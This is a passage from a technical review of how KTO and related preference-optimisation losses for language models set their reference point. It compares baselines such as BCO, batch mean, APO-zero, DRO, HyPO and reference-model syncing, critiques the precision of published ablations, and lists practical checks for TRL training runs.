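The effect on the trained model was much larger. In the ablation, LLaDA-8B-Instruct trained with and without the batch mean, and a GPT-4o mini judge compared its answers with those of the untrained model. A tie counted as half a win:

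| β | Learning rate | Win rate, no baseline | Win rate, batch mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.4% | 64.7% |

A 6% cut in noise seems unlikely to produce gains of five to nine points. The batch mean more plausibly helped because it followed the log-ratios as they moved, as BCO's midpoint does, while the baseline of zero stayed fixed. The ablation did not test KTO's mismatched estimate, so it shows only that the batch mean worked better than zero.

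The best of these runs produced the paper's headline result, a win rate of 65.9% on the kto-mix-14k dataset, with a 90% confidence interval from 63.7% to 68.0%. The win rate on UltraFeedback was 62.3%. For comparison, the datasets' own desirable answers beat the untrained model 70.1% and 61.6% of the time. A second judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave 63.8% and 62.2%.

When the baseline is the batch mean, each answer contributes to its own baseline. Its distance from the baseline is therefore only (m − 1)/m of its distance from the mean of the other answers, where m is the number of answers in the batch. With eight answers, this acts like lowering β by an eighth. With one answer, the distance from the baseline is always zero, so the loss never saturates.

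The batch mean also depends on the mix of labels. Suppose a batch has one desirable answer at +10 nats and seven undesirable ones at −10. The mean is −7.5, so the desirable answer is 17.5 nats from it and each undesirable one only 2.5. At β = 0.1, σ′ is 0.126 for the desirable answer and 0.246 for the others, so the rarer label loses about half its weight relative to the others. BCO's midpoint would be 0, equally far from both groups. This may partly explain why ELBO-KTO did worse after losing desirable examples than after losing undesirable ones, even with λ_D · n_D equal to λ_U · n_U.

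### Fixing the reference point at zero

The cheapest option is not to estimate anything. APO-zero belongs to Anchored Preference Optimization, a family of losses that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues introduced in 2024. For a pair, its loss is

(1 − σ(β · r_w)) + σ(β · r_l)

This is KTO's loss for the two answers with z0 = 0 and equal weights. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the family as a way to limit how far the probabilities of the two answers drift.

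In the example with log-ratios of −10 and −30, the DPO loss is already low because the preferred answer's log-ratio is 20 nats higher. The APO-zero loss is 0.78, and almost all of it comes from the preferred answer, which is less probable than it was under the reference model. Training therefore pushes that answer's probability back up.

The choice between APO-zero and BCO depends mainly on whether that push is desirable. If the preferred answers are better than what the model usually writes, there is a good case for making them more probable in absolute terms. If they are only the better of two poor answers, the model should probably write both less often, and a baseline of zero works against that. Jung and colleagues' results favour letting the baseline fall, but the results come from models already fine-tuned on the preferred answers, which had less to gain from making those answers even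 more probable.

Cesa, Hehn and colleagues (2026) also drop z0, the KL term, in *LaneRoPE*. Their method lets a model write several solutions to a mathematics problem in parallel, in "lanes" that can read one another. They trained the model with KTO on correct and incorrect solutions written by the base model. They left out the KL term because it requires extra computation and because the new model starts out close to the one that generated the data. The second reason justifies a z0 near zero at the start of training, but not later.

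A baseline of zero caused a problem even at the start of training, because the modified architecture gives the data slightly lower probabilities than the original model does, especially at 1.5 billion parameters. These differences add up over a long solution. If each of 4,000 tokens loses 0.01 nats, the log-ratio starts at −40, where σ′ at β = 0.1 is only 7% of its maximum, so a desirable solution would have hardly any effect on training.

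Cesa and colleagues respond by keeping the sigmoid for positive inputs and replacing it with a straight line for negative ones, so that the loss never saturates for an answer on the wrong side of the reference point. The printed line, −x + ½, slopes the wrong way and would push desirable solutions further down, so the minus sign must be a mistake. With the sign corrected, the slope is 1 below the reference point and at most ¼ above it. An answer's weight therefore changes by a factor of four as it crosses the reference point, which makes this loss more sensitive than KTO's to a small error in z0.

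At −40 nats, the new curve also has a slope of 1 for a desirable solution but 0.018 for an undesirable one, which is on the saturated side. A baseline that followed the batch, such as BCO's midpoint, would have moved to −40 and kept both kinds of solution near the steepest part of the ordinary sigmoid. KTO's own estimate would not have helped much, because a general fall in probability would also lower the log-ratios of the mismatched pairs until the clamp set the estimate to zero.

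Training still worked without z0. With four lanes, the 7-billion-parameter model's majority-vote accuracy, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, rose from 52.1% to 64.1%, compared with 57.9% after fine-tuning on example solutions. Cesa and colleagues did not run a version with z0, so the result doesn't show how dropping it affected accuracy.

### A reference point for each function

A whole answer is a coarse unit for code, where one faulty function can make an otherwise correct program fail. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, split programs into functions and test each one separately. Every function s_i gets its own label, its own log-ratio r_i, summed over its own tokens, and its own reference point:

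z_i = KL(π_θ(s_i | x, s_1, …, s_(i−1)) ‖ π_ref(s_i | x, s_1, …, s_(i−1)))

The reference point here is the KL divergence for one function, given the prompt and the functions before it. The training loss adds a KTO loss over functions to the usual KTO loss for the whole program.

A smaller unit, such as a function instead of a whole program, needs a smaller reference point. The KL divergence of a program is the sum of the divergences of its parts, each averaged over the code that comes before it. If a program has a KL divergence of 20 nats and four similar functions, each function accounts for about 5 nats. A correct function with a log-ratio of 8 is 3 nats above its own reference point but 12 below the program's. At β = 0.1, using the program's reference point would cut the function's weight by about a quarter.

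The definition is harder to put into practice. KTO's method of mismatching prompts and responses has no obvious counterpart here, because pairing the beginning of one program with a function from another produces even stranger text than pairing a tax question with a recipe. The paper's main text defines z_i but doesn't specify how to estimate it.

The gains over ordinary KTO were small and appeared mainly on the harder benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct improved from solving 11.5% of problems to 12.8% on BigCodeBench Hard, and from 11.6% to 12.7% on LiveCodeBench. BigCodeBench Hard has 148 tasks, so the first gain is two more solved problems, but Nechnech and colleagues found an advantage on both benchmarks across three seeds.

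The improvement probably came from the extra labels. When Nechnech and colleagues removed the cases in which a function's label disagreed with the program's, the score fell back to 11.5% on BigCodeBench Hard and 11.9% on LiveCodeBench. Those runs still had a loss and a reference point for each function, so finer reference points alone did little to raise the scores.

### A learned baseline

One can also train a network to predict the baseline for each prompt. Direct Reward Optimization (DRO), which Richemond and others proposed in 2024, starts from the identity in the first section, R(x,y) = β · r(x,y) + β · log Z(x). It replaces the unknown last term with the output of a value network, V(x), and minimises the squared remainder:

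½ · (R(x,y) − β · r(x,y) − V(x))²

The policy and the value network train together. Each prompt in the data needs one answer and a numerical reward, such as 1 for a desirable answer and 0 for an undesirable one. Although the data contain no second answer to the same prompt, the value network can use similar prompts to learn what reward to expect.

The gradient of this loss with respect to the policy's parameters is −β · (R − β · r − V) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x). This is the KL-penalized policy gradient from the previous section with V(x) as the baseline, so an error in V shifts the solution in the same way. An error in the baseline changes an answer's weight in KTO, whereas in DRO it changes the log-ratio that minimizes the loss for that answer. If the current log-ratio lies between the correct target and the wrong one, the error can make the update move the answer's probability in the wrong direction.

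Training V jointly removes these errors if the data contain enough information, since only the right V lets the loss reach zero for several answers to one prompt. With a single answer per prompt, V(x) can memorise each answer's reward, which makes every remainder zero while the policy stays at the reference model and learns nothing. The method therefore depends on a value network that generalises across prompts instead of memorising them. It also requires training that network, whereas BCO's δ is a single running number.

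### When the reference model prefers the rejected answer

DPO has no z0, but the reference model still sets a baseline for each pair. Let Δ_θ be log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x), the margin by which the policy favours the preferred answer, and let Δ_ref be the same margin for the reference model. The DPO loss is −log σ(β · (Δ_θ − Δ_ref)), and the pair's weight is σ(−β · (Δ_θ − Δ_ref)).

Yuan and colleagues study pairs with a negative Δ_ref, where the reference model assigns the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. A pair's weight shrinks once the policy does better than the reference model, even if the policy still assigns the rejected answer the higher probability. They call this premature satisfaction. In their example, β is 1, Δ_ref is −3 and Δ_θ is −1, so the weight has already fallen to 0.12 while the rejected answer is still more probable under the policy. The weight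 is the same at β = 0.1 with margins ten times as large.

Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces Δ_ref with max(0, Δ_ref). In the example, the weight rises to σ(1) = 0.73. DPO's loss falls as the difference in log-ratios, r_w − r_l, grows. When Δ_ref is negative, HyPO first subtracts |Δ_ref| from this difference, so the policy has to make up for the reference model's whole error before the loss starts to saturate. This requires no extra computation.

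Yuan and colleagues measured Δ_ref on the UltraFeedback training data for three reference models based on Llama-3-8B and found that about 45% of the pairs had a negative margin even for the strongest model. They trained base and instruction-tuned Mistral and Llama 3 models and report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, which would raise a score of 20% to about 28%.

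The gain is large, but "premature" is a loaded term. DPO aims for the RLHF optimum, in which a slightly preferred answer can remain less probable than its rival if the reference model gave the rival a much higher probability. In the previous section's example, 60% of raters preferred an answer that the optimal policy produced 14% of the time. HyPO gives up that optimum on nearly half the pairs so that the ranking by probability agrees with the labels.

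Length affects that ranking because an answer's log-probability is a sum over tokens, so longer answers tend to have lower values. A negative Δ_ref may therefore mean only that the preferred answer is longer, in which case HyPO would keep training the policy to overcome a difference in length.

### Resetting the reference model

The remaining option is to change the reference model and keep the baseline formula. In Humanline, Liu and colleagues periodically copy the policy's weights into the reference model. Immediately afterwards, the two models assign the same probability to any given answer, so every log-ratio is log 1 = 0. The KL divergence is then also zero, and the mismatched estimate, the batch mean and BCO's midpoint for the current batch all equal it.

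The error in the reference point grows again after each sync as the policy moves, but frequent syncing keeps it small. If the error grows by 0.1 nats per step, it reaches 100 nats after 1,000 steps without syncing. With a sync every ten steps, it never exceeds 1 nat, which at β = 0.1 changes an example's weight by at most 11%. Each sync must also reset any running average, such as BCO's δ, to zero, or the average will carry over a value measured against the old reference model.

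Syncing also means the loss no longer measures how far the policy has moved since the start of training. An answer that has gained 40 nats since then would have almost no weight in ordinary KTO, but a sync returns it to the reference point with full weight, and training pushes it up again. If the models sync at every step, σ′ is always 0.25 and saturation disappears. KTO then raises the log-probability of desirable answers and lowers that of undesirable ones at a constant rate, with no limit on how far they can fall. Humanline also clips the probability ratio of each token, so its results don't measure the effect of syncing alone.

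The anchor to the original model weakens too. In the first two-answer example, the RLHF-optimal policy favours A by 16 to 1 at β = 1. If training reached that optimum, synced the reference model to it and then reached the new optimum, the odds would be 256 to 1, the same as halving β. The trainer also can no longer score the data under the reference model once and store the results.

### The options side by side

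The extra computation in the table is relative to ordinary KTO without an estimate, or to DPO for HyPO.

| Baseline | Extra computation | Data needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched pairs (KTO) | One or two forward passes per example | Binary labels, at least two examples per batch | Measures answers the policy would not write, and can't go below zero |
| Midpoint of the two labels (BCO) | Almost none | Binary labels of both kinds | Lags behind the policy and ignores differences between prompts |
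| Batch mean (ELBO-KTO) | Almost none | Binary labels, ideally mixed in each batch | Shifts with the balance of labels and reduces the rarer label's weight |
| Zero (APO-zero, LaneRoPE) | None | Binary labels or pairs | Stays behind when all log-ratios fall together |
| One per function (Nechnech and colleagues) | Unit tests, plus an estimate for each function | Programs that split into testable functions | No simple estimator, and labels only as good as the tests |
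| Learned value (DRO) | Training a second network | A numerical reward for each answer | The network memorises rewards, or its errors move the policy's target |
| Clipped reference margin (HyPO) | None | Pairs | Weaker anchor to the reference model, and sensitivity to answer length |
| Synced reference model (Humanline) | Copying weights and rescoring the data | Binary labels or pairs | Loss of saturation and drift from the original model |

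## Judging why training succeeds with a crude estimate

KTO produces good models even though its reference point may be several nats off. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with KTO, using the mismatched estimate, and separately with DPO, then paid annotators to compare each model's answers with those in the OpenAssistant dataset. The annotators preferred the KTO model's answers 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's answers 62.1% of the time. Each figure comes from 214 comparisons, and the difference is statistically significant. Either the errors in the estimate are usually small, or something in the method makes them harmless.

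### The ablation

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to measure what that part contributes. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran one on Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, which they trained on UltraFeedback for one epoch. They tested the trained models on general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), short programs (HumanEval), mixed reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH), questions in several languages (TydiQA) and open-ended instructions (AlpacaEval 2).

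| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond fine-tuning | 57.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 58.2 | 40.0 | 30.1 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 58.0 | 50.0 | 30.7 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at 0 | 58.5 | 49.5 | 30.7 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
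| KTO, log-sigmoid value | 58.3 | 42.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO, linear value | 57.3 | 42.0 | 28.8 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |
| KTO, no reference model | 57.5 | 47.5 | 29.5 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 9.7 |

Fixing the reference point at zero lowered KTO's score by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH, and left MMLU and HumanEval almost unchanged. Keeping only one answer per prompt, which halves the data, lowered scores by about as much. Even without an estimate, KTO beat DPO by 9.5 points on GSM8K and 4.9 on BBH. Changing the shape of the value function lowered scores more. Replacing the sigmoid with its logarithm removed nearly all of KTO's lead over DPO on GSM8K and put KTO slightly behind on BBH, and replacing it with a linear function brought BBH close to zero.

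### How precise the scores are

Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that changing KTO's design makes it significantly worse, but their results are too imprecise to show this for the reference point.

All the GSM8K scores in the ablation are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 questions, though the paper doesn't give the number. Its separate table of recommended settings seems to use the full test set of 1,319 questions, since scores such as 60.20 and 57.92 correspond to 794 and 764 correct answers out of that total.

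With 200 questions, the standard error is 3.5 points for a score near 50% and 5.0 points for the difference between two independent scores. The loss of 4.0 points is eight questions, or 0.8 standard errors. If both models answered the same 200 questions, a paired test could be more sensitive, but a loss of eight questions would be significant at the 5% level only if the models' results differed on at most 12 questions. That is unlikely here, because the evaluation sampled answers at temperature 0.7, and even two runs of the same model would probably differ on more than 12. The log-sigmoid's loss of 11.0 points is 2.2 standard errors, so it is less likely to be chance.

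The BBH result may be firmer, but the paper doesn't report how many questions it used for this test either. A loss of 3.6 points would be about four standard errors on the full benchmark of about 6,500 questions, but only 1.6 on 1,000 questions.

All six scores fell when the reference point was fixed at zero, which is weak evidence of a real difference between the two trained models. But each row appears to come from a single training run, so the random seed could explain part of the difference. Nechnech and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct with KTO three times and found that scores on seven coding tests varied between runs with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.7 points. If the seed mattered as little in the Zephyr runs, it would not explain a loss of four points. However, Nechnech and colleagues changed the model only slightly, with a low-rank adapter and a small learning rate,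 and evaluated it without random sampling, so their results probably underestimate the variation for Zephyr.

BBH scores also changed a lot with other settings. Raising λ_D from 1 to 1.33, which is still within the recommended range, lowered the BBH score by 7.2 points, twice the drop from fixing the reference point at zero.

### What a comparison with zero can measure

The ablation compares the mismatched estimate with a reference point of zero, and has no run with an accurate KL divergence. Suppose the true value was 8 nats late in training and the estimate averaged 3. The ablation would then measure the effect of moving from 3 to 0, while the harm done by the bias is the effect of moving from 8 to 3, which can't be inferred from the first. Setting the reference point to zero also removes the estimate's batch-to-batch noise, so the ablation can't separate the effect of changing the average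 from the effect of removing the noise.

Ethayarajh and colleagues do not report the values of ẑ0 in these runs. If ẑ0 was clamped to zero most of the time, as in the KTO run that Jung and colleagues plotted, the two runs had nearly the same loss function and the gap is mostly chance. If ẑ0 averaged 2 nats, removing it would have changed an example's weight by at most about 22% at β = 0.1, and a four-point drop would be surprisingly large for such a small change.

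If anything, the choice of model made the estimate look more useful. Zephyr-β-SFT had been fine-tuned on a different dataset, UltraChat, and the paper recommends estimating the reference point in this case. A model already fine-tuned on the desirable answers might have lost less without the estimate.

### Correct signs are not enough

KTO's labels fix the direction of each answer's push, so a wrong reference point can change only its strength. This is the simplest explanation for KTO's tolerance of a crude estimate, but correct directions were not sufficient in the linear variant. Its loss for a desirable answer is λ_D · (1 − (r − z0)), apart from constant factors. Because z0 is detached, the gradient is −λ_D · ∇ log π_θ(y|x), which does not depend on the reference point. Errors in the reference point therefore cannot affect this run, and every push has the direction its label requires, yet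 BBH fell to 6.1.

No reference point would have changed the collapse, so it can't be evidence that an accurate one is valuable. It is better evidence that saturation matters. With a linear value function, the loss keeps falling as an undesirable answer becomes less probable, and the gradient doesn't shrink. The gradient does shrink with a sigmoid centred on zero, and BBH stayed at 49.0. Having a region of high weight seems to matter much more than its exact position.

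How the linear model failed is less clear. It still scored 42.0 on GSM8K and did better than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, so it had not lost the ability to reason or write. BBH is scored by exact match, so a change in the model's answer format could explain part of its drop on that benchmark.

The labels also don't fully determine what a model learns when two answers share most of their text. Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, trained models to call software tools, using correct calls and copies with a deliberate error. The two versions often differed by only a few tokens, and DPO lowered the probability of both. Cui and colleagues therefore used KTO instead, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score for tool names and parameters from 64.67 to 73.38.

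They explain the advantage with KTO's gradient, which they derive with z0 held constant:

gradient = −a_w · ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) + a_l · ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)

Here a_w and a_l are the example weights of the correct and the faulty call. (Their printed formula for the weights has σ(1 − c) where it should have 1 − σ(c).) Both weights are positive, so the labels determine the sign of each term. The tokens before the first difference appear in both calls, so the net push on them is a_w − a_l. Cui and colleagues assume that a_w is larger, which would raise the probability of the shared text.

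Whether it is larger depends on the reference point. With λ_D = λ_U and a higher log-ratio for the correct call, a_w exceeds a_l exactly when z0 lies above the midpoint of the two log-ratios. Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratios are 12 and 2, with a midpoint of 7:

| Reference point | σ′, correct call | σ′, faulty call | Net push on the shared text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.178 | 0.248 | Down |
| 7 | 0.235 | 0.235 | None |
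| 12 | 0.250 | 0.197 | Up |

If nothing else affects these tokens, training changes the probability of the shared text until the midpoint reaches z0. An error of 5 nats in a fixed reference point therefore shifts the midpoint by 5 nats. Spread over 50 shared tokens, that is 0.1 nats each, which changes each token's probability by about 10%. The gap between the correct and the faulty call still widens, because both terms push the differing tokens in the right direction. This is a good reason to expect training to tolerate a crude estimate on data of this kind, where the model has to learn what distinguishes the two calls. Cui and colleagues did not vary or remove the reference point, so their results don't test this.

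### A small β

A second explanation is that β shrinks the errors before they reach the sigmoid. At β = 0.1, as the section on gradients showed, an error of 5 nats changes an example's weight by a factor of at most 1.65. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* gives a second limit on this change, which is β²/(6√3) per nat for λ = 1. The largest possible weight is β/4, so at β = 0.1 the limit is 3.8% of the maximum weight per nat, or 19% for 5 nats.

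The KTO paper varied β on the same model and data, with the estimate in place:

| β | GSM8K | BBH | Largest factor for one weight, error of 5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.0 | 49.8 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 45.0 | 51.8 | 12 |

At β = 0.01, an error of 5 nats has almost no effect on the weights, and the model did about as well as at 0.1. An accurate reference point can't have been essential to that result unless the errors were far larger than 5 nats. GSM8K scores fell at β = 0.5, as we would expect if errors did more harm there, but BBH scores barely moved, and a larger β also changes saturation for every answer, even with a perfect reference point. Repeating the comparison between ẑ0 and zero at each β would separate the effect of errors from that of saturation. If errors in the reference point caused the fall, the gap between ẑ0 and zero should be widest at 0.5.

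### Starting at the reference model

Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the estimate is exact. It can become badly wrong only after the policy has diverged from the reference model. A reference point fixed at zero is also exact at the start, which may be why fixing it did so little harm.

The learning rate in the ablation probably kept the policy close to its starting point. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that their experiments use DPO's default learning rate unless stated otherwise, and they give no other rate for these runs. They now recommend a learning rate two to ten times higher for KTO, because its log-ratios tend to be much smaller than DPO's. At the 8-billion-parameter scale, that means 5 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁷. A user who follows this advice moves the policy further in one epoch than the ablation did, so the errors can grow larger.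 The paper reports good results at the higher rate with the estimated reference point, but no matching runs with the reference point fixed at zero.

How far the answers have moved also determines how much an error matters. An overestimated reference point acts much like a larger λ_D, and the KTO paper includes a sweep of λ_D with λ_U fixed at 1:

| λ_D | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
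| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Doubling λ_D lowered the score on GSM8K by 10.5 points and on BBH by 7.3. An overestimate of the reference point can also double the weight of desirable answers relative to undesirable ones. With β at 0.1, this takes an overestimate of 4.6 nats if the log-ratios are +20 nats for desirable answers and −20 for undesirable ones, but 17 nats if they are +5 and −5. This suggests that the balance between the labels matters a good deal, but that an error in the reference point can hardly change it while the log-ratios are small. The comparison is rough, because a real error changes over time and its effect on an answer depends on the answer's distance from the reference point.

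The variant with no reference model shows that the estimate can be too crude. This variant treats π_ref as giving every possible answer the same probability. The distance from the reference point is then log π_θ(y|x) + H, where H is the policy's entropy, the average of −log π_θ over its own answers. (The paper prints a minus sign before H, but the definition of the KL divergence gives a plus.) If an answer has a log-probability of −150 and H is 140, the answer is 10 nats below its reference point and has a high weight. If we fixed the reference point at zero instead, as in ordinary KTO, the answer would be 150 nats below it, and its weight at β = 0.1 would be about a millionth of the maximum.

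A reference point of zero works in ordinary KTO because subtracting the reference model's log-probability already brings every answer's reward close to zero. Without the reference model, the reference point has to make this correction. The variant without a reference model reached 47.5 on GSM8K and 51.6 on BBH after Ethayarajh and colleagues raised λ_D to 1.75, but it was more sensitive to λ_D than standard KTO, and scores were several points lower at 1.5 and 2.0.

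### Ignoring answers that look mislabelled

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute part of KTO's success to saturation, which means that a desirable answer with a very negative log-ratio has little effect on training. They argue that this helps because such an answer may be mislabelled.

The three value functions treat such an answer very differently. The table gives the weight of a desirable answer at β = 0.1, leaving out constant factors:

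| Distance from the reference point | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 nats | 0.018 | 0.98 | 1 |
| −20 nats | 0.105 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 1 |
| +20 nats | 0.105 | 0.12 | 1 |
| +40 nats | 0.018 | 0.018 | 1 |

The sigmoid and the log-sigmoid behave alike above the reference point but in opposite ways below it. If a bad answer is mislabeled "desirable", its probability still falls as training lowers the probability of similar answers correctly labeled "undesirable". By −20 nats, the mislabeled answer's weight has dropped to 42% of its initial value under the sigmoid but risen to 176% under the log-sigmoid.

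The log-sigmoid's poor scores fit this account but could have another cause. A log-sigmoid loss has a finite target that moves with the reference point, while KTO's loss for a single answer has no such target (see the earlier section on optima). The same crude estimate could therefore do more harm to the log-sigmoid variant. Jung and colleagues' BCO uses a log-sigmoid with a different baseline and did better than KTO, so the log-sigmoid shape alone can't explain the poor scores. Ethayarajh and colleagues infer the noise because many people with conflicting preferences labelled the public datasets. Flipping a known share of the labels and comparing the losses would test the noise account directly.

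The account, if it is right, explains why KTO tolerates bad labels but not why it would tolerate a bad reference point. An overestimated reference point also suppresses the gradient from correctly labelled desirable answers that are hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge the risk of underfitting and suggest a lower β and more epochs. The lower β would also reduce the effect of the error in the reference point.

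Another of their experiments shows that the width of the high-weight region can change what a model learns. They trained with desirable examples only, so every update pushed the probability of an answer up. At β = 0.01, where even an answer 50 nats from the reference point keeps 94% of the maximum weight, the scores nearly matched those of supervised fine-tuning on the same answers, with 1.5 against 1.0 on GSM8K and 33.4 against 33.2 on BBH. At β = 0.1, GSM8K rose to 12.5 and BBH fell to 29.5. Both runs pushed in the same direction, so unless the differences are due to chance, they came from the pattern of weights. Errors in the reference point also change that pattern, although less drastically than a tenfold change in β.

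### Whether the KL term discourages blunt changes

The KTO paper gives the reference point a more active role. It argues that if the policy raises a desirable answer's reward "in a blunt manner", the KL term also rises and the policy makes no progress, so it has to learn exactly what makes the answer desirable. If this were true, a crude estimate might be good enough as long as it still rose with blunt changes.

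Detaching z0 undermines this argument, as shown in the section on gradients. Suppose a desirable answer and the reference point both rise from 2 nats to 12. The loss does not improve, but the answer's weight stays at its maximum of 0.250. Had the reference point stayed at 2, the weight would have fallen to 0.197. A reference point that rises as much as the answer therefore prevents saturation from slowing a blunt change.

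The undesirable answers don't reliably provide the missing restraint on a blunt rise. In the tool-calling example, the pair has log-ratios of 12 and 2. If the reference point is fixed at zero, training pushes the shared text down, which opposes a blunt rise. If the reference point has followed the desirable answer up to 12, training pushes the shared text up, so the moving reference point encourages the blunt rise that, according to the argument, it prevents.

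In the paper's experiments without prior fine-tuning, DPO made answers much longer and some models invented whole conversations, while KTO kept the average length roughly constant. This might mean that KTO makes more precise changes, but the paper doesn't report answer lengths for KTO with the reference point at zero, so we can't attribute the difference to the KL term. The paper also reports that when the learning rate is too high, the log-ratios of desirable and undesirable answers fall together. The reference point fails to prevent this blunt change, which is evidence against it being a strong brake.

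### The defence from human bias

Ethayarajh and colleagues also defend the bias by comparing it with the availability heuristic, which leads raters to lean on answers they have rated recently, but the resemblance is limited. A microbatch usually contains answers from different raters in an arbitrary order, so it doesn't match what any one rater had just seen. In UltraFeedback, the dataset used in the ablation, a language model produced the ratings. ẑ0 also measures how much the current policy has changed the probability of each answer, which a rater who labelled the data before training could not have known.

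The paper's general framework offers a better defence. It defines a family of human-aware losses in which the reference point is the average reward over some distribution Q of answers, and it leaves the choice of Q open. In KTO, Q is the policy itself, while DPO fits the definition with Q concentrated on the rejected answer. On this view, the KL divergence is one reasonable reference point among several, and a different average over answers would give another member of the family rather than a mistake. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave to future work which Q best describes human judgement. The KL divergence therefore need not be the right reference point, but the framework doesn't settle whether the mismatched average is a good choice.

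### What independent experiments add

Searches of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no independent KTO experiment that samples answers from the policy to measure the true KL divergence, shifts ẑ0 by known amounts, or changes only the microbatch size. The closest experiments change the baseline together with something else, or study a KL estimate used for a different purpose.

ELBO-KTO's comparison of the batch mean with zero, described in the previous section, is the closest test of a baseline inside KTO's sigmoid, but it doesn't include the mismatched estimate. Nechnech and colleagues used KTO to train DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct on its own programs and, separately, on programs written by a Qwen model. With the Qwen programs, its score fell from 12.2% to 11.5% on BigCodeBench Hard and from 12.7% to 11.2% on LiveCodeBench, but rose from 79.3% to 80.5% on HumanEval. They suggest that log-ratios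 are noisier on another model's programs. That would affect the reference point too, but the training examples themselves also changed, and the fall on BigCodeBench Hard is one problem out of 148.

The nearest evidence on batch size comes from *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses a KL penalty to preserve a model's earlier skills while it learns new ones. With Qwen3-1.7B, using 16 examples per KL estimate instead of 8 helped the model retain its mathematical skill substantially better, and going from 16 to 32 added little. This fits noise falling with the square root of the sample size. But training differentiates this penalty, so noise in it enters the update directly, whereas in KTO the noise only changes the example weights.

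*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports that, in small problems where the optimal policy is known exactly, training with one biased estimate of the KL penalty's gradient converged to a policy other than the optimal one. The same difference limits how far this result applies to KTO, because a detached reference point has no gradient.

The missing experiment is to train the same model with the reference point set to the mismatched estimate, to zero, to a KL divergence measured on fresh samples, and to that measured value shifted up and down by 5 or 10 nats. Existing methods would suffice, but the tests would have to be more precise than those in the original ablation. On all 1,319 GSM8K questions, the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of 1.9 points, so even a real loss of four points would be only about two standard errors in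 a single pair of runs.

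## Spotting a bad reference point during training

No published experiment has established how large an error in the reference point KTO can tolerate, so users have to measure the error in their own runs. TRL's "kl" curve helps only partly, because it plots the estimate, not the KL divergence itself. A few checks before training and one small sampling job during it provide most of the missing information.

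### Before the first update

Hugging Face currently requires more than one example per device and sequential sampling for KTO. It recommends at least four examples per step and an effective batch of 16 to 128. TRL's defaults are eight examples per device and no gradient accumulation, so a run on one device has an effective batch of eight, below the recommended minimum. An older edition of the *TRL documentation* recommended 8 to 32 and suggested smaller batches for small datasets, whereas the current page suggests more epochs. Anyone still following the older advice may have very few mismatched pairs per step.

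Gradient accumulation enlarges the effective batch but doesn't improve the estimate of the reference point, because the code computes and clamps a separate ẑ0 for each microbatch before it adds up the gradients. Summing the gradients partly cancels the random errors but not the bias from clamping. Adding devices does improve the estimate, at least in the 2025 code, which combines their averages before clamping.

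The order of the rows in the file also needs checking. Hugging Face's TRL converts paired data into labelled answers automatically, but its 2025 code doesn't shuffle the result. It is safer to convert the data and shuffle the rows before passing them to the trainer.

Next, print a few dozen mismatched pairs and count how many join a prompt to an answer written for that same prompt. There are two less obvious faults to look for:

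- A leftover example keeps its own answer. With 8,001 examples and a batch size of eight, the last chunk holds one example, and shifting a list of one changes nothing. The 2025 code checks only the configured batch size, so it raises no error. Deleting one row fixes this.
- Long prompts can cut off the mismatched answers. TRL now truncates sequences from the right at 1,024 tokens by default. If it treats mismatched pairs the same way, an answer joined to a 1,000-token prompt keeps only 24 tokens, and its log-ratio will be close to zero however far the policy has moved.

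A final check is to log the first step. The two models are still identical then, so "kl" and both rewards should be zero up to rounding, and with λ_D = λ_U = 1 the loss should be 0.5. Any other result means that the models differ or that the code scores them differently. One possible cause is active dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network. TRL turns dropout off by default.

### Faults in released and home-made code

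Curves logged by TRL's KTO trainer before version 0.8.2 may be wrong even where training was sound. The release notes for that version, Hugging Face's *ORPO Trainer & Vision LLMs support for SFTTrainer, KTO fixes*, list a fix for "interleaving, reporting, and hanging bugs" (#1499) and one for metric logging (#1514). The notes for version 0.12.0, Hugging Face's *Major and breaking changes*, list fixes for empty prompts (#2093) and for a logged metric unrelated to the reference point (#2094).

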